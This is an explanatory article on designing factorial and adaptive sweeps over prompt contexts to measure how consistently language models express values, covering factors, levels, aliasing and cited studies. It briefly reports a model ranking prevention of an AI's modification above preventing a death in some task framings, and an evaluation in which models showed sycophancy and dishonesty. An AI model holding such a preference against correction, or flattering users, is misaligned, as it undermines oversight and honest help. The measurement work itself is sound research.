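# Designing factorial and adaptive sweeps over prompt contexts to test the consistency of language-model values

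## What does a sweep over contexts measure that a single prompt cannot?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, and developers train it to answer questions and carry out tasks as an assistant. Its answers tend to favour some things over others, such as honesty over loyalty or free markets over redistribution. Researchers call these tendencies the model's values, often without assuming the model holds them as a person does. They measure these values with questionnaires from psychology and political science or with dilemmas they write themselves.

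A model's answers also depend on the context, which is everything in the prompt besides the question: the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), any persona the model has to play, the language, the earlier conversation, and the answer format. The same model can take different positions in different contexts. A context sweep puts the same value questions to a model in many deliberately varied contexts and measures how much the answers change.

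### How an answer becomes a value score

The simplest instrument is a rating scale. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) uses a 57-item questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. Each item describes a person, such as someone who finds it important to look after the people close to them, and the model rates how similar it is to that person from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Three items measure each of 19 values. The score for a value is the average of its three ratings minus the model's average rating over the whole questionnaire, because some respondents rate everything high. A model that rates the three items for one value 6, 5 and 6, and averages 4.2 overall, scores 5.67 − 4.2 = 1.47 on that value.

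Dilemmas also need a grading step, because the answers are free text. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026), each scenario sets two values against each other. A second model, the grader, reads each answer and rates from 1 to 6 how closely it matches each value. The study collects five answers to every scenario in every condition, so each final score averages 30 or 45 graded responses.

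A third method uses choices instead of scales. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) made models choose between two outcomes at a time, such as a sum of money and a death averted, and fitted a utility to each outcome from these choices.

### One prompt gives one point

A model's score on any instrument is specific to the context in which it answered. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) showed early on how much context matters, using the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 propositions with four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and no neutral option. Ten of twelve earlier studies that had given the test to language models used prompts that pressed the model to pick one of the four. When Röttger and colleagues removed that pressure, even the most compliant of their ten models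 failed to give a valid answer about a quarter of the time.

Röttger and colleagues then reworded the opening question in ten equivalent ways. GPT-3.5 scored (−1.5, −1.9) on the test's economic and social axes when asked how it "perceives" the proposition, and (−3.2, −4.4) when asked to "state" its opinion. Those scores are further apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own chart for 2020. The sampling temperature, which controls how much randomness enters the choice of words, was zero, so the difference comes from the wording and not from random sampling. When GPT-3.5 answered in free text instead of multiple choice, it switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 propositions, and never switched the other way. Röttger and colleagues advised researchers to limit claims about a model's values to the setting they tested.

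Those models are now old, and later evidence is mixed. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared a Schwartz questionnaire with scenarios that ask the model to decide what to do. Across reworded prompts, the standard deviation was 9.3% of the mean for questionnaire scores and 2.5% for scenario decisions. Translating the questionnaire barely changed the value profiles, with correlations of at least 0.954. *GYROval* (2026) likewise found that language, temperature and explicit reasoning hardly affected a model's profile when the questions were structured scenarios, although an earlier study by the same group, using single attitude questions, had found large effects of language. Some of the instability that Röttger and colleagues saw therefore probably comes from the questionnaire format.

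Results from a well-built scenario may still depend on context. The two studies with stable results varied wording, language, temperature and reasoning, while Trhlik and colleagues varied the task. They embedded each choice in the writing of a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or gave no task. On Llama-3.3-70B, switching between two tasks significantly changed the model's choices among countries in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for paraphrases and 5% for temperature. (At the usual significance level, chance alone would produce about 5%.) Giving no task is also a choice of context, and perhaps an unusual one, since all five models leaned further towards countries of the Global North in that condition than on average across the five conditions.

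### The parts of a sweep

The rest of this section uses an invented example in which a company wants to know how firmly a model favours honesty towards customers. The company writes 20 statements, such as "a seller should mention a product's faults even at the cost of a sale", and the model rates its agreement with each from 1 to 6. Each statement is called an item, and the rating is called the value score.

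The company varies three features of the context. Each feature is a factor, and each setting of a factor is a level:

- persona: a nurse or a sales agent;
- language: English or Spanish;
- the rest of the system prompt: one general line, or a page of customer-service rules.

Each combination of levels, such as a sales agent answering in Spanish under the general line, is called a cell. Three factors with two levels each make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cells. Because a model can give different answers to the same prompt, the company asks every item five times in every cell. These repeated answers are called replicates. The whole sweep takes 8 cells × 20 items × 5 replicates = 800 calls to the model.

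In symbols, the score for item *i* in context *c* on replicate *r* is

y(c, i, r) = f(c, i) + e(c, i, r)

where f(c, i) is the score the model would average over endless repetitions of that item in that context, and e is the chance deviation of one particular answer. A single call returns one value of y and cannot tell f from e. Repeating the call many times pins down f, and with it the whole distribution of answers given *c* and *i*, but only for the one context. How f changes with *c* remains unknown until somebody changes *c*.

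Replicates matter for value questions because a model's answers can vary even when the prompt stays the same. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran two strong models five times on a subjective task, predicting which emoji goes with a tweet, at a temperature of only 0.2. The five answers differed on over half of the queries. Without replicates, a researcher could easily mistake this variation for an effect of context.

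### Four quantities

Let m(c), the score for context c, be the average of f(c, i) over the items. Let w(c) be the weight of context c, with all weights summing to 1. The weights can be equal or reflect how often users encounter each context. A sweep can then measure four things.

- The average over contexts, M = Σ w(c) m(c), which states where the model stands overall.
- The spread over contexts, the square root of Σ w(c) (m(c) − M)², which states how far a typical context lies from that average.
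- The largest shift, max m(c) − min m(c), which compares the two most distant contexts.
- The crossing share, the total weight of the contexts in which m(c) falls on the wrong side of a threshold.

Suppose the company tests two models and counts any score below 3.5, the midpoint of the scale, as against honesty. The results below are invented and use equal weights.

| Persona | Language | System prompt | Model A | Model B |
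|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | English | General | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Nurse | English | Service rules | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| Nurse | Spanish | General | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Nurse | Spanish | Service rules | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Sales agent | English | General | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Sales agent | English | Service rules | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Sales agent | Spanish | General | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| Sales agent | Spanish | Service rules | 4.5 | 2.0 |
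| **Average** | | | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| **Spread** | | | 0.07 | 1.34 |
| **Largest shift** | | | 0.2 | 3.5 |
| **Crossing share** | | | 0% | 25% |

The two models have the same average, but Model B chooses against honesty in a quarter of the contexts. A company that tested only in English would have judged Model B the more honest model.

The choice among the four depends on what the result is for. An average suits a comparison of models in ordinary use, provided the weights roughly reflect that use. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release may care far more about the worst context, which makes the largest shift the natural target. The largest shift depends heavily on which contexts the sweep includes, however, and finding it often requires a deliberate search. It also doesn't show how much a typical context moved the model.

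A model's scores can also have a sizeable spread across contexts without crossing the midpoint, or cross it with a small spread if they lie close to it. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gave the Political Compass Test to five models in English, Spanish and French. Mistral Large moved from −4.87 on the economic axis in English to −6.59 in Spanish, but all five models stayed on the economic left in every language. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) swapped one side's contested political terms for the other's. The average difference in stance was only 0.74 points on a five-point scale, but among open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download), the change of terms alone reversed the side the model took in 16.9% of matched pairs.

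The number of crossings also depends on whether the researcher counts them before or after averaging over items. In the paraphrase experiment of Röttger and colleagues, GPT-3.5 always stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant but contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 propositions. In Trhlik and colleagues' study of utilities, the rankings of 50 outcomes in any two contexts correlated at 0.96 on average, but 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model traded one for the other was 2.47 times as high in one context as in another. A researcher interested in particular trade-offs should therefore compute the four quantities for each item as well as for m(c).

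Some positions get no score because the model declines to take a side. *POW* (2025) borrows the Overton window, the range of views a society treats as acceptable, and maps which political views a model will espouse, stay neutral on or refuse to endorse. A sweep should count refusals separately in each cell, because dropping them from the averages loses this information.

### Spread and direction in a large sweep

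Zhang and colleagues ran a sweep of this kind on 106 models. They placed each of 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, in 625 contexts, which took about 150,000 queries per model. The contexts cover every combination of four factors (economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy) at five levels each. Answers are scored from 0 to 1, with "very important" as 1.00, "rather important" as 0.66, "not very important" as 0.33 and "not at all important" as 0. For each context, averaging the items relevant to each of ten Schwartz values gives a profile of ten numbers, so each model has 625 profiles.

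Zhang and colleagues project the cloud onto a two-dimensional map with UMAP, which places similar profiles close together. They measure the cloud's spread by its radius, the size of an ellipse fitted around it. The radius varies widely between models, from 0.065 for GPT-4.1-mini to 0.480 for Claude Opus 4.6. For direction, they draw an arrow from the centre of the cloud to the centre of the human survey answers and record its length and its angle (the displacement angle).

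These numbers are harder to read than a spread in scale points. UMAP stretches some distances and shrinks others, so a radius twice as large need not mean answers that vary twice as much. Nor does an angle on the map tell anyone which value has moved. For that, Zhang and colleagues return to the ten original values and fit a curve to the shift away from a neutral prompt as the pressure *p* rises from 0 to 1:

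shift ≈ χp − γp²

Here χ is the sensitivity of the value to mild pressure and γ the rate at which the effect levels off. With χ = 0.4 and γ = 0.2, half pressure shifts the score by 0.15 and full pressure by 0.20. Social norms significantly affected eight of the ten values and hierarchy six. Power, stimulation and hedonism moved most easily, while universalism and benevolence stayed nearly still. This kind of breakdown, factor by factor and value by value, is more use to somebody who has to fix a model than the radius is. (Dividing up the total variation into shares for each factor is a further step.)

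### Wanted and unwanted movement

So far every shift has counted the same, but an operator who asks for a persona wants the answers to change. Trhlik and colleagues left personas out of their experiment because a shift is expected when the prompt tells the model to be someone else. However, nobody wants the answers to change because the options are labeled 1 and 2 instead of A and B. A model with no spread at all would correctly ignore the labels, but it would also fail to adopt the persona.

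Suppose a Model C scores 5.4 in all four nurse cells of the example and 3.6 in all four sales-agent cells. Its average is again 4.5, its spread is 0.9 and its largest shift is 1.8. Its scores vary much more than Model A's, but only with the persona. If the company meant the persona to make a difference, that variation is not a fault.

The researcher must therefore decide which factors ought to matter before measuring consistency. This means dividing them into target factors, whose effect on values the study is meant to measure, and nuisance factors, which should carry no value content. Value consistency is how little the score moves when the nuisance factors change and the target factors stay fixed. In the example, with persona as the target and the other two factors as nuisances, Model C has a spread of zero within each persona. Model B has a spread of 0.11 as a nurse and 1.46 as a sales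 agent, because its honesty as a sales agent depends on the language of the conversation.

It is not always obvious which features of a prompt are nuisances and which should affect the answer. Language looks like a nuisance when the question is about honesty, but less so when it is about customs that differ between countries. The writing task is even harder to classify. A school essay and a video script call for different tones, and perhaps different degrees of frankness, but it is hard to see why they should call for different views on the worth of a life. Yet in the experiment by Trhlik and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing the modification of an AI above preventing one death for six of seven world regions when the task was a school essay, for two when it was a video script, and for none under the other three conditions. Researchers can accept that the task may change the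 style of an answer and still count this change in ranking as inconsistency, but they have to state the rule before they look at the scores.

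## Which features of the context should be varied, and at which levels?

A prompt has far more features than a sweep can vary, so the researcher has to pick a handful of factors and a few levels for each. The table lists six common candidates and the deployment situation each one represents.

| Factor | What it stands for in deployment | Example levels | Usual role |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | A company's standing instructions | One general line; a page of service rules | Target if the text bears on the value, otherwise nuisance |
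| Persona | A role that the company or the user assigns | None; nurse; sales agent | Target |
| Language | Users in different countries | English; Spanish | Nuisance, except for local customs |
| Conversation history | A question that comes late in a long session | None; unrelated work; a user arguing for one side | Nuisance if unrelated, target if persuasive |
| Answer length | Some users want a verdict, others an essay | One sentence; 5 arguments; 20 arguments | Nuisance |
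| Answer format | Software reads a number, a person reads prose | Rating; choice of two; free text | Nuisance |

The roles in the last column are defaults and can change with the value under study. The user's apparent identity is another feature that could be varied, and it works rather like a persona given to the user instead of the model.

### System prompts and personas

Most levels change more than one thing at once. In the honesty example, the page of customer-service rules differs from the general line in both content and length, so either could cause a drop in scores. A third level, an equally long page about formatting dates and file names, would separate the two effects.

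The wording of personas causes a similar problem. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested models for classic psychological effects, such as conformity to a group, with an agreeable persona, a disagreeable persona and no persona. The one-sentence persona descriptions shared words with several of the outcomes, so a model could produce an effect by echoing its instructions. A "scrupulously honest nurse" would have the same defect in a study of honesty, so it is safer to describe the persona's job without naming the value being tested.

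A persona can also change how sensitive a model is to other factors. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) used a test suite they built, PERSIST, to collect over two million responses, mainly from 25 open models. The models rated statements from two personality questionnaires on a five-point scale. An antisocial persona lowered scores on desirable traits and raised them on undesirable ones. A persona with the diagnostic features of schizophrenia made answers vary more when the question order changed, and a Buddhist monk persona made them vary less. A researcher who tests a nuisance factor under only one persona may therefore misjudge its effect under others.

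### Language and translation

Changing the language of a question also changes its text. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* first changes both together and then varies the text separately. The main experiment used the official English, Spanish and French versions of the Political Compass Test. The models answered each proposition four times per language at a temperature of 0.5, each time in a new conversation so that earlier answers could not influence later ones.

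The shifts differed in direction. On the economic axis, GPT-3.5 scored 4.78 points further right in French than in English, while GPT-5.2 scored 1.72 points further left. Of the ten pairs among the five models, four or five changed order between English and another language, depending on the language and the axis. Some of these changes involve models with nearly equal scores and may be due to chance.

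To test whether the official translations caused the shifts, the study repeated the experiment with new Spanish and French versions made by the translation program DeepL. The new Spanish version differed from the official one on 55 of the 62 propositions. The main experiment had found 13 robust shifts, meaning shifts that did not depend on a few propositions. Twelve of these kept their sign and stayed robust with the new translations, so the official wording cannot be the whole explanation.

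Paraphrasing changed the results more. The study reworded all three versions by translating them into German and back. GPT-3.5's rightward shift of 2.13 points between English and Spanish vanished (−0.03), and four of the five models now leaned clearly further left in Spanish than in English, compared with only Mistral Large under the official wording. Much of this change probably came from the English scores. Rewording moved four models' English economic scores 0.9 to 2.5 points to the right, which makes their Spanish scores look further left by comparison.

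The difficulty can be written as a sum. If a model answers a Spanish translation *t*, its shift from English is

shift(t) = L + T(t)

where L is the contribution of the language and T(t) that of the particular translation. With one translation, a researcher sees only the total: language and translation are confounded, because they always change together. Several independent translations show how much T(t) varies, and averaging over them reduces its influence. Anything that all the translations share still ends up in L, such as a political term with no exact Spanish equivalent. The study accordingly describes its results as effects of language and questionnaire version jointly.

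The original language of the items matters too. Translated questions can carry over cues from English, a problem that *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar* (2026) examines in Chinese benchmarks. Translations from another language inherit that language's phrasing instead. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026), for example, uses dilemmas written in Chinese and then translated into five other languages. One remedy is to write some items in each language and translate them in both directions.

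Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, did this with 847 dilemmas from an English-language Reddit forum and 1,048 from a Chinese benchmark. They also split language into two factors, the language of the story and the language in which the model writes out its reasoning. Crossing them gives four cells, including an English story with Chinese reasoning. For each of nine models they measured Y, the percentage of verdicts that blame the person telling the story. The effect of the reasoning language is the average size of the change in Y when only that language changes:

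½ ( |Y(English story, Chinese reasoning) − Y(English story, English reasoning)| + |Y(Chinese story, Chinese reasoning) − Y(Chinese story, English reasoning)| )

On the Reddit dilemmas this came to 7.2 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for the language of the story. The figures were almost the same on the Chinese dilemmas, and the first effect was still about twice the second when Google Translate supplied the translations. A sweep that translates the whole prompt changes both factors at once, so it cannot separate their effects.

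However, the instruction that set the reasoning language may have contributed to the larger effect. For example, telling the model "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese" assigns a persona as well as a language. When Li and colleagues told models to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards, the effect shrank but did not disappear.

If the answers are free text, the prompt's language can also affect the grader's accuracy. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, found that models used as graders are less stable in languages with little training data. In *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026), even GPT-5.2's accuracy at judging values differed by 26 percentage points between its best and worst languages when it was given only definitions. A detailed rubric narrowed the gap for Gemini 3.1 Pro from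 16 points to 11. An apparent change in the target model's values may therefore be a change in the grader's accuracy. Researchers can check the grader against human ratings in each language, or avoid needing a grader by asking the target model for a number, as the Political Compass study did.

### Conversation history

Two studies of conversation history seem to contradict each other. Both gave models personality questionnaires, either asking each question in a new conversation or keeping all earlier questions and answers in the context. In PERSIST, history made answers more variable for the 19 models below 50 billion parameters and less variable for the four larger models. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that history mostly made answers more consistent.

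Sandhan and colleagues gave seven models a 120-item questionnaire. They varied five sources of inconsistency: temperature, the wording of the answer options, their order, the instruction, and the phrasing of the items. Each source had three variants, and each model took the questionnaire once with each variant. Among other things, they measured the percentage of items that received the same score all three times. Including the conversation history raised this percentage in 26 of the 35 combinations of model and source. For example, when the instruction varied, the percentage for Llama-3.3-70B rose from 13% to 77%.

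Model size explains part of the disagreement. In the condition closest to the PERSIST test, where only the phrasing of the items varied, history raised agreement from 47% to 73% for Llama-3.3-70B and from 54% to 63% for Llama-3.1-405B. For Llama-3.1-8B, agreement fell slightly, from 55% to 51%. The two studies found effects in the same direction for these three models, but PERSIST included many more small models.

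The contents of the history probably matter too. Sandhan and colleagues kept the questions in a fixed order and used one variant throughout each run. They argue that the earlier answers act as worked examples of how to use the scale. Tosato and colleagues used up to 250 runs with changing paraphrases, so a model's early answers had more chances to diverge, and each run then continued from a different history.

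A simple model, which neither study fitted, shows how history can work in both directions. Let d(t) be how far the answer to question *t* lies from the model's average answer to that question, and suppose that

d(t) = a · d(t−1) + u(t)

where *a* is the share of the previous deviation that carries over and u(t) is a new random disturbance. Without history, *a* is zero and the spread of the answers equals the spread of u. With history, the spread settles at the spread of u divided by √(1 − a²). If *a* is 0.8, carry-over alone makes the spread 1.67 times as large. The worked examples would have to shrink the new disturbances by more than 40% before history made the answers steadier overall.

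Models differ greatly in how much their earlier answers affect later ones. Sandhan and colleagues falsified the history so that the model seemed to have chosen the neutral option every time. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo went from picking that option two or three times in 120 items to picking it 30 to 35 times. Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B switched to it completely. Large models can also be unstable. When history was included, the agreement of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, fell from 64% to 14%.

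Adding conversation history can reduce the spread of scores across nuisance factors and still move their average, so a sweep should report both. With history added, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo became more consistent in most of the CAPE tests, but their personality profiles also shifted the most.

Both studies used a history made of other questionnaire items, which few real users would produce. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) distinguishes conversations in which someone tries to change the model's position from material the model reads during a task. A sweep could therefore use four levels: no history, unrelated work, reading that touches on the value, and deliberate persuasion. Keeping the last three equally long prevents length from becoming another confound.

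### Answer length and format

*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) compared short decisions with long answers in five families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models first chose one of two actions in each of 1,360 everyday dilemmas. Each action came with a list of the values it supports, and a rating algorithm developed for online games estimated which values tended to win. The models then wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments about each dilemma, starting with the most important. GPT-4o labelled the values in each argument, and values that tended to appear early scored high.

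The value scores from short decisions correlated only weakly with those from long answers, though training the models as assistants improved the match somewhat. Part of the mismatch may come from the scoring, because the scores for short decisions use choices, while those for long answers use the order of arguments. Comparing answers with different numbers of arguments avoids this problem, and those correlations were also generally weak. Scores from 10 and 20 arguments agreed better with each other than either did with scores from 5. A study of length should use the same scoring at every level if possible. For example, one grader could rate the position taken in both the one-sentence answer and the essay.

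Small format changes can have large effects, at least in older models. GPT-4-Turbo gave the same score on 84% of the CAPE items when it took an unchanged questionnaire three times without conversation history. When the answer options came in a different order each time, this fell to 45%. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, it fell from 87% to 12%. Newer models may do better, but testing a second order takes little extra effort.

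### Choosing the factors

The best source of factors is real use, including the system prompts a company has written, the languages its customers speak, and the length of their conversations. The researcher lists the features that vary there and marks each as target or nuisance, then runs a small screening test to decide which to include in the full sweep.

Using only 50 scenarios, *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) varied separate components of the prompt, including the framing of the context and the definition of the value, and counted how often the answers matched the most common one. Changing the definition made more difference than changing the framing. Under most variants, the answers agreed on whether a value was encouraged or discouraged and differed only in how strongly. Given this result, a researcher could test more levels of the definition and fewer of the framing.

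For the honesty study, a screening test could begin with one baseline context and present all 20 statements five times, which takes 100 calls. It would then change one factor at a time, to the level that differs most from the baseline, and repeat the 100 calls. With six factors, the test takes 700 calls. If repeated answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of each average is 0.5/√100 = 0.05, and the standard error of the difference between two averages is √2 × 0.05 ≈ 0.07. A shift smaller than about 0.14, or two standard errors, could easily be chance.

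A small measured shift doesn't prove that a factor is harmless, so the company needs a limit below which it no longer cares, such as 0.3 points. If answer length shifts the average by 0.05, the true shift is probably below 0.05 + 0.14 = 0.19, and the company can drop that factor. If option order shifts it by 0.2, the true shift could be as large as 0.34, which is above the limit, so the company has to keep the factor or run a larger test. The company should also look at individual statements, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out in the average.

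A serious weakness of screening one factor at a time is that it can drop a factor whose effect depends on another. In the Political Compass study, Qwen-2.5 showed no robust shift between languages with no persona and the official wording, so a screening test would have dropped language. But when the study gave it five political identities from Argentina, such as Peronist and libertarian, it showed robust shifts between languages under four of them. In the honesty example, language likewise has a large effect on Model B only when the model plays the sales agent. Running the screening test under two contrasting personas doubles the number of runs but catches cases like these.

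Dropping a factor means holding it at one level and reporting that level. Several minor nuisance factors can also be merged. For example, option labels, option order and the opening sentence could become a single layout factor, with each level a specific combination of the three. The sweep then can't show which part of the layout caused a shift, but this is often acceptable for nuisance factors. Language should normally go through the same screening, since it doesn't always matter. *Knowing But Not Doing*, for example, found nearly identical profiles in English and Chinese.

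### Fixed and sampled levels

A company that serves customers in five languages wants to know how a model behaves in those five. These languages are fixed levels, which means the researcher chose each one for its own sake and the results apply only to them. Results from five hand-picked European languages, for example, give little evidence about how the model behaves in Thai or Swahili.

Paraphrases, by contrast, matter only as examples of the many ways a user might put the question. If the researcher draws them at random from a large pool, they are sampled levels, and the average and spread of their scores estimate those of the whole pool. How broad the pool is depends on how the paraphrases were produced. Tosato and colleagues had a Qwen model write 100 versions of each question and checked them by hand, but even these may not resemble the questions a hurried customer would ask.

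When a factor's levels are sampled, the researcher needs many of them. If scores differ between paraphrases with standard deviation *s*, an average over K paraphrases has a standard error of at least s/√K, however many replicates the researcher runs of each. The relative error in estimating *s* is roughly 1/√(2(K − 1)), assuming the scores follow a bell curve, which gives 50% for 3 paraphrases, 24% for 10, and 7% for 100. Three variants, as in CAPE, can be enough to show that phrasing matters, but they give only a rough estimate of how much.

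The same factor can be fixed in one study and sampled in another. System prompts are a fixed factor for a bank testing its own two, and a sampled factor for a regulator who draws 50 at random from those in use. Test items can also be fixed or sampled. The Political Compass study treats its 62 propositions as a fixed set, so its error intervals show how much a result depends on particular propositions but do not cover political questions in general.

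Levels also have to differ enough to matter while staying close enough to real use to be relevant. Comparing a nurse persona with a teacher persona will probably show a smaller persona effect than comparing a nurse with a con artist, so persona will account for a smaller share of the variation.

### Combinations to leave out

Some combinations of levels are impossible, such as replying with a single digit and giving 20 arguments. If answer format has two levels (digit and prose) and answer length has three, crossing them gives six combinations, but length doesn't apply to the digit. The simplest solution is to merge the two factors into one with four levels: a digit, one sentence of prose, 5 arguments and 20 arguments.

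Tosato and colleagues note that reordering the items adds variation only when the model can see its earlier answers. A sweep should therefore vary item order only at the levels that include history, because at the other levels different orders would repeat the same test.

Other combinations are possible but strange. An Argentine political identity may have different associations in French than in Spanish, so the Political Compass study left such personas out of its main comparison. Whether to exclude them depends on the purpose of the test. A company can remove a Spanish-speaking sales agent if it will never deploy one, but someone testing how a model behaves under misuse may want the combinations that ordinary customers would never produce.

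Some models can't be tested in every cell of the design. Li and colleagues could use only nine of their 13 models in all four combinations of story and reasoning language. Gemini-2.5-Flash and o4-mini did not reason in Chinese even when told to, and two other models produced no separate reasoning. Even among the nine, compliance with the instruction to reason in English about a Chinese story ranged from 0 to 97%. When the researchers kept only models that complied well, reasoning language still had a larger effect than story language on the Chinese dilemmas, but the ratio of the two effects fell from about 2.1 to 1.6.

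A few trial calls in each doubtful cell will reveal most of these failures before the full sweep. The researcher should then finalize the list of excluded combinations and keep any later refusals in the data. A model's refusal to play a dishonest sales agent is a response to the context, and deleting the cell would hide it.

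## How can the features be combined without testing every combination?

After choosing the factors and levels, the researcher has to decide which combinations, or cells, to run. The number of cells grows fast as factors are added. Six factors with three levels each make 3⁶ = 729 cells, and asking 20 items five times in each would take 72,900 calls. Most large sweeps therefore run only some of the cells, and the choice of cells determines which effects they can detect.

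### Changing one factor at a time

The plan that needs the fewest tests starts from a baseline context and changes one factor at a time, like the screening test in the previous section. In 2026, participants in a training programme for AI safety research applied this plan to alignment evaluations, which are tests for unwanted behaviour. In a five-day project, they tested 14 models for dishonesty, attempts to persuade the user, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They used only seven base prompts across the three tests. GPT-4o-mini rewrote these prompts in 26 ways, from typos and formatting changes to shifts in tone. Each model answered every base prompt 20 times and every variation four times, and other models graded the answers.

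The results were noisy and didn't support the participants' expectations that stronger models would react less to rewording and that deeper changes would matter more than typos. The clearest effect was that presenting a request as hypothetical made models more sycophantic. This effect was larger in less capable models, though mostly because of a few weak Llama models. In the sycophancy test, nearly every model's score changed more between variations than between repeats of an unchanged prompt, so rewording had some influence. The evidence for this was weaker in the other two tests.

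Much of the noise comes from small samples. The honesty test had two base prompts, so each variation produced eight yes-or-no grades per model. If a model is dishonest half the time, the share of dishonest answers among eight has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 8) ≈ 0.18. The standard error is 0.08 for the 40 baseline answers and about 0.19 for the difference between the two shares. Even a shift of 0.35 in the share could therefore be chance.

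The participants next wanted to run a grid over combinations, because a real prompt probably contains several variations at once and their effects may build up. But a complete grid was too large to run. If the 26 variations could each be turned on or off independently, the grid would have 2²⁶ cells, or about 67 million.

### What one-at-a-time testing misses

Suppose the company from the earlier example suspects three factors, each of which is either off or on:

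- A: the model plays a sales agent instead of a nurse;
- B: the conversation is in Spanish instead of English;
- C: the answer options run from 6 down to 1 instead of from 1 up to 6.

The value score is now the share of statements on which the model puts the sale ahead of honesty. The true score is 0.2 in every context except those that combine the sales agent with Spanish, where it is 0.6. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example ignores chance variation.

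One-at-a-time testing uses four cells: everything off, only A on, only B on, and only C on. All four score 0.2, so the company wrongly concludes that the model is consistent. The statistician George Box illustrates the same problem in *Articles and Reports by George E.P. Box* with rabbit breeding, which also depends on bringing two factors together.

A full factorial design runs all eight cells and reveals the rise:

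| A (sales agent) | B (Spanish) | Score with C off | Score with C on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| On | Off | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Off | On | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| On | On | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The main effect of a factor is the average score with the factor on minus the average with it off. For A this is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, and B has the same effect. For C it is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. Turning on the sales agent raises the score by 0.4 in Spanish and by nothing in English. By convention, the interaction AB is half the difference between those two changes, (0.4 − 0) / 2 = 0.2. The main effect of A does not match its effect in either language, so reporting only main effects would mislead the company.

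A factorial design also uses calls more efficiently, as the lecture notes *Multi-Factor Experiments* point out. Every cell in the full design contributes to every main-effect comparison, so 800 calls give 400 answers on each side. One-at-a-time testing splits the same 800 calls among four cells and compares 200 answers with 200, which doubles the variance of each estimated effect.

Researchers can usually run a full factorial when they have only a few factors. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) uses four cells to cross whether users disclose a political identity in their message with whether they state an opinion. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* uses 12 cells, with 20 random seeds in each. It crosses three personas with two task descriptions, which either name the psychology experiment or present it as routine work, and two versions of the content,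 the textbook material or an invented equivalent. Crossing task description with content can separate a model's reaction to the experiment's name from its familiarity with the material.

*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) crosses three output formats, three personas and three degrees of urgency, which makes 27 cells. It measures the interaction of all three factors as

I = Y(all three changed) − [Y(baseline) + Δ(format) + Δ(persona) + Δ(urgency)]

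where Y is the model's performance and each Δ is the effect of changing one factor alone. This number is a useful warning that a combination behaves unexpectedly, but calling it a three-way interaction is misleading. In the honesty example it would be 0.6 − (0.2 + 0 + 0 + 0) = 0.4, although option order plays no part. A three-way interaction in the usual sense would mean that the interaction between persona and language itself changed with option order. To find out which factors are responsible, a researcher also has to look at the cells in which only two of them changed.

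### Running a fraction of the cells

A fractional design saves cells by leaving some out according to a rule. To halve the example, write "off" as −1 and "on" as +1, and keep only the cells in which C equals the product of A and B:

| A | B | C = A × B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | +1 | 0.2 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 0.2 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 0.2 |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 0.6 |

The average is now 0.4 with C on and 0.2 with C off, so option order seems to have an effect of 0.2, but its true effect is zero. This happens because the column for C is identical to the column for the interaction AB, so these four cells measure only the sum of the two effects, 0 + 0.2. Statisticians use the term "aliases" for effects that a design can't separate.

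The four scores also fit another explanation. If the score were 0 with every factor off and each factor independently added 0.2, the three cells with one factor on would each score 0.2 and the cell with all three on would score 0.6. The two explanations imply different scores for the cell with every factor off, which the half fraction leaves out, so running that one extra cell would distinguish between them.

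*Blocking of full factorial designs*, from NIST's statistics handbook, gives an algebra for finding all the aliases. Any column multiplied by itself gives a column of +1s, written I. Multiplying both sides of C = AB by C therefore gives I = ABC. Multiplying that by A gives A = BC, and by B gives B = AC. Every main effect in this half fraction has an interaction as its alias, so the design is safe only if interactions are small, an assumption the handbook calls the sparsity of effects.

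In an example from the handbook, a half fraction estimates one effect well and another badly. The handbook lists eight measurements from a full design with three factors, X1, X2 and X3. The effect of X1 is 8.5 from all eight measurements and 8 from the half fraction, but the effect of X2 is 1.5 from all eight and 16 from the half fraction. The X2 estimates differ because this fraction subtracts the interaction between X1 and X3, which is −14.5, from the effect of X2.

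A design's resolution indicates how serious its aliasing is. It is the number of letters in the shortest product that equals I, so the half fraction with I = ABC has resolution III.

- At resolution III, main effects can be aliases of interactions between two factors.
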